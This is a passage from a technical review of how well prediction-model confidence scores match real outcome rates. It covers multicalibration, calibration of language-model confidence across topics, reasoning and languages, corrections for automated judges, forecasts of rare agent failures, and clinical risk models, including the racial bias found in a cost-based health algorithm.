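In simulations, their test found real miscalibration more often than five alternatives did, and tests that sorted cases only by the score did worst. Random forests worked well as the residual model for auditing a logistic regression but poorly for auditing another random forest, which had already captured most of the patterns that such models can find. The test is designed to find small subgroups, but the miscalibrated subgroups in these simulations contained at least 30% of the cases, so the results provide little evidence about rare regimes.

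They also audited two models trained on real data, using a tolerance of 0.05. The first, a random forest, predicted whether patients at a San Francisco hospital would return within 30 days. The test showed that the model overestimated this risk, and the early peak suggested that the error affected a small subgroup. After the score, the most useful variable for locating the error was how often a patient had been in contact with the hospital. The second model, a neural network that detects toxic comments, underestimated toxicity for a wide range of comments. The most useful variable after the score was whether a comment concerned Black identities.

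A significant result indicates that a miscalibrated regime exists, which can justify collecting the data needed to locate it. A non-significant result is much less informative, because some tests miss most of the miscalibration in the models they examine. *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (2026) applied an earlier test that checks predictions against a calibration band. That test detected problems in only two overfitted models, and only when 60% of the data was used for training.

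### Learned groups and slices with many errors

A correction can also learn groups of inputs instead of estimating a separate error for each input. *Beyond Probability Partitions* (Yang, Zhan and Gan, 2023) trains a model on validation data to divide the inputs into two groups, then fits temperature scaling within each group on separate held-out data. The method repeats this with several divisions and averages the corrected probabilities. Two groups per division worked better than more, probably because smaller groups have too few cases for fitting each temperature.

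The grouped version had a lower ECE than ordinary temperature scaling fitted on the held-out data for all nine image classifiers listed. The largest improvement was from 4.85% to 4.14%, but for most classifiers the difference was less than 0.1 percentage points. Learning the groups and temperatures together on the same data gave a higher ECE than ordinary temperature scaling for every classifier, a clear sign of overfitting. ECE was measured over all inputs, so these results do not show whether the method reduced errors in particular regimes.

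Slice discovery methods look for groups of inputs on which a model makes many mistakes. *Domino* (2022) represents images using a network that places images and text in the same space, then clusters them, taking the model's errors into account. The shared space lets the method describe clusters in words. The regions in the language-model study had no such descriptions. The method needs only the model's outputs. In tests with known slices, both its representation and its clustering outperformed earlier methods. *Domino* leaves to future work improving the search for weak slices, in which the model does only slightly worse.

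An analyst who searches only for slices with low accuracy could miss overconfidence in slices with few errors. For example, if a model answers 90% of the questions in a slice correctly but gives each answer a score of 0.99, it is wrong ten times as often as its scores imply. The search may also turn up slices that have many errors but are well calibrated, because their scores are correspondingly low.

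All methods that search a learned representation depend on what information it retains. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that training teaches networks to ignore variation irrelevant to their task, such as differences in how hospitals acquire images. If that variation causes failures but leaves little trace in the representation, clustering will not separate the affected images. A second network trained on the representation can bring out a faint trace, but it cannot restore information the first network discarded.

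## Language models: one correction for many kinds of question

A language model answers questions about medicine, law, programming and trivia through the same interface, so one kind of confidence score often has to serve them all. Developers can obtain the score in several ways. They can read it from the token probabilities, which the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. For a multiple-choice question, the score is then the probability of the chosen option. For a free-form answer, they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and compute

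score = p(True) / (p(True) + p(False))

Probabilities of 0.6 for "True" and 0.2 for "False" give a score of 0.75. Developers can also ask the model to state a percentage or ask a second model to rate the answer. Neither method requires access to the first model's probabilities.

With any of these scores, calibrating over a mixture of questions can leave the score too high for some kinds of question and too low for others. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is overconfident about citations to the mathematical literature and underconfident about US state capitals, although its scores are perfectly calibrated overall. Suppose both kinds of answer have a score of 0.7, but 95% of the capitals and only 45% of the citations are right. With equal numbers of each, 70% of all answers are right, which matches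 the score. If users start asking for citations four times as often as capitals, that falls to 55%, and the score is too high on average.

Detommaso and colleagues also note that the answer to a given question may be either right or wrong, so its true probability of being correct is 0 or 1. In that case there is no irreducible loss, and all of the Brier score that remains after perfect score-only calibration is grouping loss. The practical importance of that loss depends on how much of it an analyst can remove using observable features of the question and answer.

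Users' questions don't come with recorded attributes such as age, so the researchers create groups in two ways. They cluster questions with similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), and they ask the language model yes-or-no questions about each user question. They then multicalibrate the scores over these groups with the patching algorithm. To reduce overfitting, one variant patches all answers in a group with scores up to some value, not just those at a single score level, so each estimate uses more cases.

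### Groups based on the model's reasoning

Errors can also cancel within a topic. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) show this in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, using the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. They took confidence scores for Qwen3-8B, calibrated them by topic, and looked at computer-security questions with scores between 70% and 80%. The percentages they report imply the following counts:

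| Reasoning | Answers | Mean score | Accuracy | Signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers several plausible answers | 34 | 75.6% | 50.0% | −25.6 |
| Does not | 53 | 76.4% | 90.6% | +14.2 |
| All | 87 | 76.1% | 74.7% | −1.4 |

An audit by topic and score would have found almost nothing wrong. The groups are small, with 95% intervals for accuracy of about 34% to 66% and 80% to 96%, but neither includes the mean score. However, the researchers chose this example as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how large such errors usually are.

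To correct these errors, they add groups based on the reasoning:

1. Cluster the questions into overlapping topics by their embeddings, which gave between 27 and 42 topics per benchmark.
2. Write ten yes-or-no questions about the reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, revises an earlier claim or checks a step independently.
3. Have another language model, the annotator, answer them for each piece of reasoning. The annotator does not see the correct answer or the confidence score.
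4. Run the patching algorithm over the topic groups and the reasoning groups together.

Calibration within topics such as medicine matters in itself, but grouping by reasoning is useful only if it reveals errors that grouping by topic does not. The reasoning does not have to describe accurately how the model reached its answer, as long as its visible features remain related to the errors. The corrected scores are not used to train the model, so they do not push it to change its reasoning.

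Adding groups does not always help, because the algorithm makes the largest available patch first. Suppose three equally common kinds of question have true rates of 1, 0 and 0.6 and scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If the only group contains the first two kinds, patching gives both the right score. If the analyst adds a group of all questions, the largest patch raises both scores of 0.2 to 0.8. All three kinds then have the same score, and if the tolerance is loose, the algorithm stops there, with a worse result than with the single group.

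Fedorova and colleagues therefore tested the method on MMLU, MMLU-Pro, and two benchmarks that require short factual answers, TriviaQA and PopQA. They used the True/False score, which came from a separate request that included the question and answer but not the reasoning. The table gives Brier scores on held-out questions. The row for a constant forecast is calculated from the model's accuracy.

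| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.3% | 75.4% | 62.0% | 21.1% |
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Constant forecast | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| Score-only correction | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

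Adding reasoning groups to topic groups lowered the Brier score by between 4.5% and 15.0%. This may be partly because the initial score was poor. On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, it was hardly better after calibration than a constant forecast, so it held almost no information about which answers were right. A better initial score would leave less for the reasoning groups to add. An obvious alternative is to show the reasoning to the model that produces the score. The researchers give reasons for preferring groups, including that the method preserves calibration by topic and works with any initial score, but they do not compare the two approaches.

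On PopQA, a single correction based only on the score cut the Brier score by more than half, from 0.382 to 0.148. But in the worst topic, the mean squared gap between the score and the observed rate was still 0.436, a typical gap of 66 percentage points. Using topic groups reduced the mean squared gap to 0.090. Using reasoning groups alone reduced it to 0.192, although the algorithm had no information about topics. On the other three benchmarks, reasoning groups alone also gave a lower worst-topic error than the score-only correction. The model's errors therefore seem to depend partly on how it reasoned, not only on the subject.

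This may also explain why the reasoning groups worked better on new kinds of questions. When the researchers fitted a score-only correction on PopQA, where most answers are wrong, and applied it to MMLU, the Brier score worsened from 0.233 to 0.439. Topic groups gave 0.432, while reasoning groups alone gave 0.240, close to the original. In all twelve pairings of a fitting benchmark with a different test benchmark, adding reasoning groups to topic groups gave better results than topic groups alone.

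#### How much depends on the annotator

For the main results, the researchers used Gemma4-31B as the annotator, a much larger model than the one that answered the questions. They repeated the test with two smaller annotators and with groups that need no annotator, based on the length of the reasoning and how often it contains words such as "perhaps" and "however". The table shows the reduction in Brier score compared with topic groups alone. All rows except the first are calculated from rounded scores.

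| Source of the reasoning groups | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5% | 9% | 8% | 5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Length and word counts | 7% | 9% | 8% | 1% |

The gain on the first three benchmarks depends heavily on the annotator. Simple text features did about as well there as Qwen3-8B and better than Qwen3-4B. The larger annotator may describe the reasoning more accurately, but factual mistakes it detects may also influence its answers. In that case, some of the gain would come from its knowledge of the subject rather than from the form of the reasoning.

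#### Unsafe responses

The researchers also applied the method to BeaverTails, a set of user requests and chatbot responses that people have labelled as safe or unsafe. Qwen3-8B reasoned about each response and then gave a probability that it was unsafe. Topic groups lowered the Brier score from 0.166 to 0.107. Adding the ten reasoning questions lowered it to 0.106, and adding five more about safety reasoning lowered it to 0.102. One of these five asked whether the reasoning described a concrete way the response could cause harm.

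The average error across topics hardly changed, but with all fifteen questions the worst-topic error rose from 0.068 to 0.106. The standard errors are 0.017 and 0.023, so the rise could be due to chance. Even so, a developer who needs reliable warnings about a particular kind of dangerous request should not rely on the better overall score.

### Calibration across languages

A question's language is easier to identify than its style of reasoning, and calibration can differ greatly between languages. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight families of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on human-translated multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the chosen option as the score. The table gives ECE on MMMLU, a version of MMLU in 15 languages including English.

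| Model | English | Average of other languages |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6% | 23.1% |
| DeepSeek | 9.1% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3 | 12.1% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8% | 21.2% |
| Phi | 20.5% | 27.1% |
| Aya | 20.7% | 26.8% |
| Mistral | 23.9% | 34.2% |
| Olmo3 | 28.7% | 27.2% |

The direction of the errors determines whether a single correction can work. LLaMA3 was well calibrated in English and underconfident in other languages, so raising all its scores would improve calibration in the other languages but make the English scores too high. A correction fitted only on English would change little and leave the model underconfident in the other languages. Aya was overconfident in every language, so lowering all its scores would at least move them in the right direction.

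Some of the LLaMA3 figures may be unreliable. For Chinese, the paper reports an ECE of 41.9%, which implies a calibration loss of at least 0.419² = 0.176. It also reports an accuracy of 23.1% and almost no ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, which would normally add about 0.18 to the Brier score. The Brier score should therefore be about 0.35, but the paper reports 0.196. At least one of these figures is probably wrong or uses a different definition.

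The gap between languages was only 1.6 points for Qwen3, which Alibaba trained on text in 119 languages, compared with 5.5 points for Qwen2.5, trained on 29. Zhou and colleagues also found that, for most non-English languages, scores from the model's later intermediate layers were better calibrated than scores from its final layer. They score an intermediate layer by applying the model's output step to that layer's internal state and taking the probability of the answer the model finally chose. They suggest that training focused on English adapts the final layer to English at the expense of other languages.

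One method chooses, for each language, the layers with lower expected calibration error than the final layer and averages their probabilities. Then fitting a separate post-hoc calibrator for each language improved calibration further. This approach needs labelled questions in every language, and these are scarcest in the languages where calibration tends to be worst. On Belebele, a reading-comprehension test in 122 languages, LLaMA3's Brier score was generally worse for languages with less text on the web.

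### Questions on which people disagree

All these measures treat each answer as right or wrong, but some questions have no single correct answer. Suppose annotators all agree on half the items in a dataset and split 60 to 40 on the rest. If the analyst labels each item by majority vote and the model always picks the majority answer, the model is right every time, and a score of 1.0 is perfectly calibrated for every item. But 40% of annotators would reject the model's answers on the ambiguous items. The majority-vote labels don't distinguish these items from the clear ones, so no correction fitted to those labels can restore the distinction.

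In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) measures the effect on two datasets that record individual judgments. CIFAR-10H has about 51 annotations for each of 10,000 small photographs. ChaosNLI has 100 annotations for each pair of sentences, and annotators judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Dogah fits one temperature to the majority labels and another to the full distribution of annotations, then uses separate items to compare the two versions by their Brier scores against the full distribution.

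The temperature fitted to majority labels did worse than the second temperature in all nine combinations of model and data. The gap was 0.002 to 0.003 for photographs, 0.045 to 0.053 for sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset, and 0.074 to 0.134 for pairs from the MNLI dataset. The second temperature was 1.26 to 3.48 times as high, so the scores needed more softening than the first one gave them. Isotonic regression also left a gap in all nine cases, so the choice of curve did not cause it.

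Some gap is unsurprising, because the second temperature was fitted to the same kind of target as the test. The gap is probably larger for language partly because of how the pairs were chosen. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) explains that ChaosNLI includes only pairs on which at most three of five original annotators agreed. Dogah appears to have fitted the first temperature on ordinary pairs, most of which are clearer. On the MNLI pairs, this temperature left an ECE of 15% to 24% even against majority labels, while the second left 4% to 5%. So the problem came partly from using majority labels and partly from a correction that suited ordinary pairs but failed on ambiguous ones. The models were also small, with at most 340 million parameters, and got only about half of the MNLI pairs right.

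Collecting several annotations per item is the direct remedy, but softening the majority labels takes less work and can also help. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) moves some of each majority label's weight to the other classes before fitting the temperature. On CIFAR-10H, this cut ECE, measured against sampled individual annotations, from 4.29% to 1.57% for one network and from 4.48% to 2.37% for another. The method assumes some disagreement without measuring which images are ambiguous, so it can improve average calibration while still treating clear and ambiguous images alike.

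### Correcting automated judges with human labels

Because human labels are expensive, developers often ask a language model to judge whether answers are acceptable. Fedorova and colleagues suggest this as a possible source of calibration labels, but warn that a judge's verdicts may not match people's. A common remedy is to have people check a small random sample and use it to correct the judge's average:

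estimate = mean of J over all answers + mean of (H − J) over the checked sample

where J is the judge's verdict and H is the human's, each coded 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. The expected value of the estimate is E[J] + E[H] − E[J] = E[H], the rate at which people would accept the answers. This holds however poor the judge is, provided that the checked answers are a random sample of the rest. A poor judge only makes the estimate less precise.

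The same argument does not apply to separate categories. If b is the average of H − J over all answers and b_c is its average within category c, then adding b to the judge's average in every category leaves a signed error of b_c − b in category c. The average of these errors, weighted by category size, is zero by definition, so the overall estimate can be exactly right even when the estimate for every category is wrong.

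Suppose a chatbot gives equal numbers of writing and mathematics answers. A judge accepts 80% of each, but people would accept 90% of the writing answers and 60% of the mathematics answers.

| | Judge | Humans | After correction | Signed error, before → after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 80% | 90% | 75% | +10 → +15 |
| Mathematics | 80% | 60% | 75% | −20 → −15 |
| All answers | 80% | 75% | 75% | −5 → 0 |

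The shared correction removes the overall error but makes the estimate for writing worse. It can also leave a comparison between chatbots wrong if the judge prefers one chatbot's style, because adding the same amount to both acceptance rates does not change which one appears better.

A separate correction for each category solves this if there are enough human labels. If people and the judge disagree on about a quarter of the answers, 200 human labels give the overall estimate a standard error of about 3.5 points. Splitting those labels evenly among 20 categories gives each category 10 labels and a standard error of about 16 points. An analyst can then either adjust the shared correction only part of the way towards each category's own estimate, as advertisers do when clicks are scarce, or collect more labels for the categories that matter most.

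### Forecasts of agents' rare failures

Confidence scores for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, can likewise be calibrated for a task without indicating which attempts at it will fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an agent's confidence scores and used AUC to measure how well they ranked successes above failures early in an attempt. The scores mainly reflected the difficulty of the task. When attempts at different tasks were compared, AUC rose from 0.825 to between 0.848 and 0.897, depending on the training method, although only one of the gains was statistically significant. When attempts at the same task were compared, AUC was 0.606 before training and 0.585 to 0.661 afterwards, with no reliable improvement.

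Failures that are too rare to appear in testing are harder still. In 2025, Jones and colleagues proposed forecasting them from near misses. They give each test input a risk score that measures how close the system came to failing, then fit a line to the highest scores:

log S(t) ≈ a·t + b

where S(t) is the share of inputs with a risk score above t. If one input in 10 scores above 2 and one in 100 scores above 3, the line predicts that one in 10,000 will score above 5. A developer can use such a line to forecast the worst case among many more inputs than they tested.

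Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, divide the error of this forecast into three main parts. The first is random noise from the particular inputs in the test set. The second comes from curvature, which occurs when the highest scores do not follow a straight line. The third arises when real use includes a rare and dangerous kind of input that the test set lacks. The line then describes only the common inputs, so the forecast is too low.

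A post-hoc shift removes the mean error over past test sets but leaves the variation between them, just as subtracting the mean bias does for temperature forecasts. Suppose the forecast for each of two systems is that the worst input will cause a failure with probability 1 in 1,000. This is right for the first system, but the second meets an unusual attack that succeeds 1 time in 10. The forecasts are therefore too low by 0 and 2 powers of ten, an average of 1. The shift raises both to 1 in 100, so the first is now ten times too high and the second ten times too low. The mean squared error falls from 2 to 1, but the developer still can't tell from the forecasts which system is at greater risk.

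A more flexible correction multiplies the forecast by a fitted number before adding the shift. This also removes errors that rise or fall in proportion to the forecast, including some caused by curvature. But it cannot distinguish the two systems in the example either, because their forecasts are identical.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested this more flexible correction in a game where a small language model had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were optimised attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while the 891 prompts used to represent deployment usually contained at least one. They fitted the correction on 33 passwords and tested it on seven others, where it reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of less than 6. Training the model itself so that its highest risk scores followed the line reduced it by a factor of about 60, or about 75 with the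 correction added.

The game was a hard test for calibration because the researchers designed it so that the test set would usually miss the rare attacks. The problem also arose on real user prompts marked as toxic, where the uncorrected forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. A shift can remove part of the errors when they are in the same direction, but how much it removes depends on how much the errors vary between test sets.

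In the other main experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding traps, and only about 0.15% of the layouts contained any traps. Correcting the forecast reduced its squared error by a factor of 6, and training the agent to fail more predictably reduced it by a factor of 14. Doing both reduced it by a factor of 52. This suggests that after training, more of the remaining error was consistent enough for a single correction to remove.

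## Whether average calibration is enough for decisions: medical risk models

Doctors often use a risk score only to help make a yes-or-no decision. If a treatment is worthwhile for anyone whose risk exceeds 10%, treating a patient with a score of 15% is the right choice whether the true risk is 12% or 18%. Errors that remain after calibration therefore affect patients only when they lead to the wrong choice. Some clinical statisticians go further and argue that doctors can safely base decisions on scores that are right only on average.

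### Four levels of calibration

In 2016, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, set out four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before:

| Level | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average score equals the overall rate of the outcome | Compare the two numbers |
| Weak | The calibration intercept is 0 and the calibration slope is 1 | Fit a logistic curve with two parameters |
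| Moderate | Among patients with the same score, the outcome occurs at the rate the score states | Draw a flexible calibration curve |
| Strong | The score is right for every combination of predictor values | Compare score and outcome rate for each combination |

Moderate calibration is another name for score-level calibration. To check weak calibration, an analyst fits

log-odds of the outcome = a + b·z

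where z is the log-odds of the score. A slope b below 1 means that the scores are too extreme. To find the intercept, the analyst fixes b at 1, and a positive a then means that the scores are too low on average. Platt scaling uses the same curve, and clinical researchers who apply it as a correction call it logistic recalibration. On the patients used to fit the correction, the corrected scores always have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, so these two numbers are no evidence that the correction worked.

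A model with perfect weak calibration can still make obvious errors. In one simulation, Van Calster and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that left out a strong interaction between two predictors. Its calibration intercept and slope were perfect on the development data, but a flexible calibration curve showed clear errors.

Another simulation shows the difference between moderate and strong calibration. It used four predictors with three possible values each, giving 81 combinations. One model exaggerated the effects of two predictors and understated those of the other two. Its calibration curve lay on the diagonal, but the outcome rates for individual combinations were scattered around the diagonal, a scatter known as grouping loss.

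Van Calster and colleagues conclude that strong calibration exists only in "utopia". It would require the true risk to follow the model's formula, including every curved effect and interaction, and the estimated coefficients to be free of error. Errors in measuring the predictors, which can differ between hospitals, make it even harder to achieve. In the simulation, even when the model had the correct formula, 10,000 patients for fitting and 10,000 for testing were too few for predicted and observed risks to match across the 81 combinations of predictor values. With 10 million for each, they matched almost perfectly.

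They also warn that aiming for strong calibration encourages complex models that overfit. Moderate calibration is a more realistic goal, and an analyst can check it with at least 200 patients who had the outcome and 200 who did not.

This argument is convincing against demanding a correct score for every combination of predictors, but much weaker against checking a few large groups, such as men and women or the patients of each hospital. Calibration within such groups is stricter than moderate calibration but far less demanding than strong calibration. Van Calster and colleagues consider such checks useful if the groups are not too small.

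### Why calibrated scores do no harm on average

The main argument for moderate calibration uses net benefit, a measure of how much good a treatment rule does:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) · t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of treated patients who have the disease, FP is the number of treated patients who do not, and N is the total number of patients. The threshold t is the risk at which treating and not treating are equally good. At a threshold of 0.2, the weight t/(1 − t) is 0.25, so treating one patient with the disease is worth as much as not treating four patients without it.

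Van Calster and colleagues prove that using a moderately calibrated score with this threshold never gives a lower expected net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one. The reasoning is short:

1. Among patients with a score of r, a share r have the disease. Treating them has an average net benefit of r − (1 − r)·t/(1 − t), which simplifies to (r − t)/(1 − t).
2. This value is positive if r is above t and negative if r is below t.
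3. A doctor who treats only patients with scores of at least t therefore treats at every score where treatment helps on average, and at none where it harms on average.
4. Treating everyone adds only scores at which treatment harms on average, and treating no one gives up scores at which it helps.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2025) prove the stronger result that no other rule based on the score alone can do better.

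Weak calibration does not provide this guarantee, and uncorrected scores can do harm. In a simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, an overfitted model had a lower net benefit at some thresholds than treating everyone or no one. Recalibrating it to the moderate level fixed this, although the true model still did better.

The guarantee requires the score to be calibrated for the patients doctors are treating now, not just for earlier ones, and the threshold to reflect the same balance of benefit and harm for every patient. Most importantly here, it concerns benefits and harms added up across patients, so one patient's gain can make up for another's loss.

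### An average gain that harms one group

Suppose two equally large groups of patients have true risks of 1.0 and 0.2, the same rates as in the example of printed and handwritten words, and every patient has a score of 0.6. The score is calibrated because the average risk is also 0.6. Treating a sick patient gains 1 unit of health and treating a healthy one loses 1 unit, so treatment does more good than harm on average when the risk is above 0.5.

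| Rule | High-risk group | Low-risk group | Average per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everyone, as the score of 0.6 implies | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Treat only the high-risk group | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The guarantee holds because using the score does as well as treating everyone and better than treating no one. Yet the low-risk patients lose 0.6 each on average and would be better off without treatment. A doctor who could tell the groups apart would avoid this harm and achieve an average gain of 0.5.

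Calibration can even cause the harm. If every patient originally scored 0.4, doctors would treat no one. Correcting the score to 0.6 raises the average gain from 0 to 0.2 but lowers the low-risk group's gain from 0 to −0.6. ECE, the Brier score and net benefit all still improve.

The threshold for treatment determines which patients get the wrong decision. At thresholds between 0.2 and 0.6, doctors treat low-risk patients who should not be treated. Between 0.6 and 1.0, they fail to treat high-risk patients who need it. Below 0.2, the shared score leads to no wrong decisions because both groups should be treated. Average calibration can therefore be enough for a cheap and safe treatment, which has a low threshold, but not for a risky operation, even with the same model and patients.

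### When calibration recovers most of the loss

Perez-Lebel and colleagues measure how much imperfect scores worsen decisions. Their measure is regret, the difference in benefit between the best possible decisions and the actual ones. They split regret into a part that calibration removes and a part that comes from grouping loss.

At a given score, let c be the observed outcome rate and t the threshold. Let U be the benefit of treating a sick patient plus the harm of treating a healthy one, which is 2 in the example. If the original score and the calibrated one lead to different decisions, the regret from miscalibration is

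U · |c − t|

The regret is zero if the original score leads to the same decision as a score of 0.6. An original score of 0.4 has a regret of 2 × |0.6 − 0.5| = 0.2. An original score of 0.9 is badly miscalibrated but has no regret, because doctors treat everyone either way.

The regret from grouping loss depends on how the true risks are distributed, which an analyst can't observe directly. Perez-Lebel and colleagues derive limits that need only c, t, U and the grouping loss G at that score:

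lower limit = U · max(0, G − V)

upper limit = (U/2) · (√(G + (c − t)²) − |c − t|)

V is the largest grouping loss possible without any wrong decisions. It equals (1 − c)(c − t) if c is at or above the threshold and c(t − c) if it is below. In the example, G is 0.16 and V is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so the regret lies between 0.24 and 0.31. The actual regret is 0.3, because the best possible gain is 0.5 and calibrated scores achieve 0.2.

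With an original score of 0.4, calibration recovers 0.2 of a total regret of 0.5. If the true risks had been 0.65 and 0.55, calibration would have recovered all the regret, because both groups should then receive treatment. In general, calibration alone is enough when patients with the same score have similar risks, or when their risks all lie on the same side of the threshold. Grouping loss does the most damage when the calibrated score is close to the threshold.

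Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested these formulas on their hate-speech classifiers at 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. Their estimate of the regret from miscalibration accounted for 88% of the variation in how much isotonic regression improved decisions. ECE and similar measures predicted that improvement very poorly. The estimated regret from grouping loss accounted for about half of the variation in the further gains from methods that also use the input, compared with at most a tenth for the other measures.

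The formulas therefore help decide whether a model needs more than calibration. However, the calculated regret may be too low because the grouping-loss estimate is a lower bound. The experiments involved text classifiers, so they provide no evidence of how large the regret is in medicine.

### Recalibrated models in new groups of patients

Clinical researchers often recalibrate a model before using it in a new population, and in some studies this works well. *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* (2026) tested how well four models predicted abnormal blood sugar in African migrants, middle-aged people in Soweto and participants in a Swedish health programme. After the researchers adjusted the intercept and slope, the calibration slope and the ratio of expected to observed cases were both close to 1 in every cohort.

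Those two results are nearly automatic, so the flexible calibration curves provide better evidence. Depending on the model, the average gap between the predicted risk and the curve was 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points for the migrants and 0.5 to 2.3 for the Swedish cohort. The choice of model still mattered, because FINDRISK was the most accurate in these two cohorts but the least accurate in Soweto, where the best model had an average gap of 1.2 points.

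*External validation of machine learning models for estimation of mortality* (2026) tested models on 5,055 patients with hip fractures. A smaller share of these patients died than in the data used to develop the models. After recalibration, the predictions matched the observed deaths well overall, and the models had a positive net benefit across a wide range of thresholds. The patients came from two hospitals under the same management, so the result is limited evidence that one correction would suit very different hospitals.

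In *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults*, Chen, Marino and colleagues (2026) applied a falls-risk model developed for people aged 65 and over to 32,410 adults aged 18 to 65 in the care of an English mental health trust. These patients had 60% more falls leading to hospital visits than the model predicted. In an earlier test on older people, there were fewer than half as many as predicted. A correction fitted to those older people would have lowered the predicted risks for the younger adults, which were already too low.

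Chen and colleagues therefore fitted a new intercept and slope to the younger adults as a whole and used the same correction for every subgroup. The ratio of observed to expected falls went from 1.604 to 1.000. Because they fitted and tested the correction on the same people, this match is little evidence about any subgroup.

Errors in the model's scores could matter for people with learning disabilities. They made up 5.5% of the patients but 24.3% of those who fell, and learning disability is not one of the model's 75 predictors. About 9.2% of them fell within a year, compared with 1.7% of the other patients. Their scores may still have been accurate, because related predictors such as seizures and a need for care may have raised them. Doctors consider preventive action at risks of 10% to 25%. A moderate error would not change the decision for most patients, whose risk is around 2%. A similar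 relative error is more likely to change it for people with learning disabilities, whose average risk is just below that range.

Errors in different groups can also cancel exactly. *Same Hospital, Different Outcome* (2026) describes a model of deaths after a stroke, fitted to 487 patients in northern Israel without using their population group. It predicted 41 deaths in total, and 41 occurred. Among Jewish patients it predicted 25.4 deaths and 31 occurred, while among Arab patients it predicted 15.6 and 10 occurred. But the evidence for a real difference is weak. The 95% interval for the ratio of observed to expected deaths includes 1 in both groups, and the test for a difference between them was only just significant (p = 0.048).

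Matching the total number of predicted cases to the observed total within each group establishes only mean calibration. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026) reports a ratio of observed to expected cases of 1.00 for Black, White, male and female patients. However, the average gap along the calibration curve was 1.5 percentage points for Black patients, compared with 0.8 to 1.2 for the other groups. The ratios alone do not show this small difference.

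A shared correction can also change which group has the least accurate scores. The model in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025) greatly overestimated the risk of unplanned hospital stays because its developers had trained it on equal numbers of patients with and without such a stay. The overestimate was somewhat smaller for African American and Hispanic patients than for white patients. If developers used the same calibration map to lower everyone's predicted risk until the average was right, they would probably underestimate the risk for African American and Hispanic patients, who might then miss extra care.

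Recalibrating a model can make its risk estimates worse. *Retrospective external validation of the Mayo Delirium Prediction tool* (2026) tested original and recalibrated versions of a model that predicts delirium in hospital patients. In a Swiss hospital, the original versions were well calibrated, including across age groups and for both men and women, while the recalibrated versions consistently underestimated the risk.

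### Scores calibrated for the wrong outcome

Checking every group does not help if the recorded outcome is a poor measure of what matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The model was meant to find patients with complex health needs, but it predicted medical costs. The researchers compared its scores with the later costs and health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital.

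The scores were well calibrated for costs in both groups, so a developer who checked that calibration by race would have found little to correct. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 and $34,059, respectively.

The scores did not, however, reflect illness equally for Black and White patients. At the threshold for automatically qualifying for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients faced greater barriers to care. Black patients were therefore sicker on average than White patients with the same costs, and better calibration for cost would not have corrected the error.

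Obermeyer and colleagues also simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This shows how large the disparity was, but it overstates what a new model could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model can only predict. When the researchers trained new models, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

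The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. On one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing cost with an index that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, without adding race to the model. Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* reports that Optum, the manufacturer, called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems also use other information to select patients. At the hospital in the study, that information made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that selected patients at random within each level of the score.

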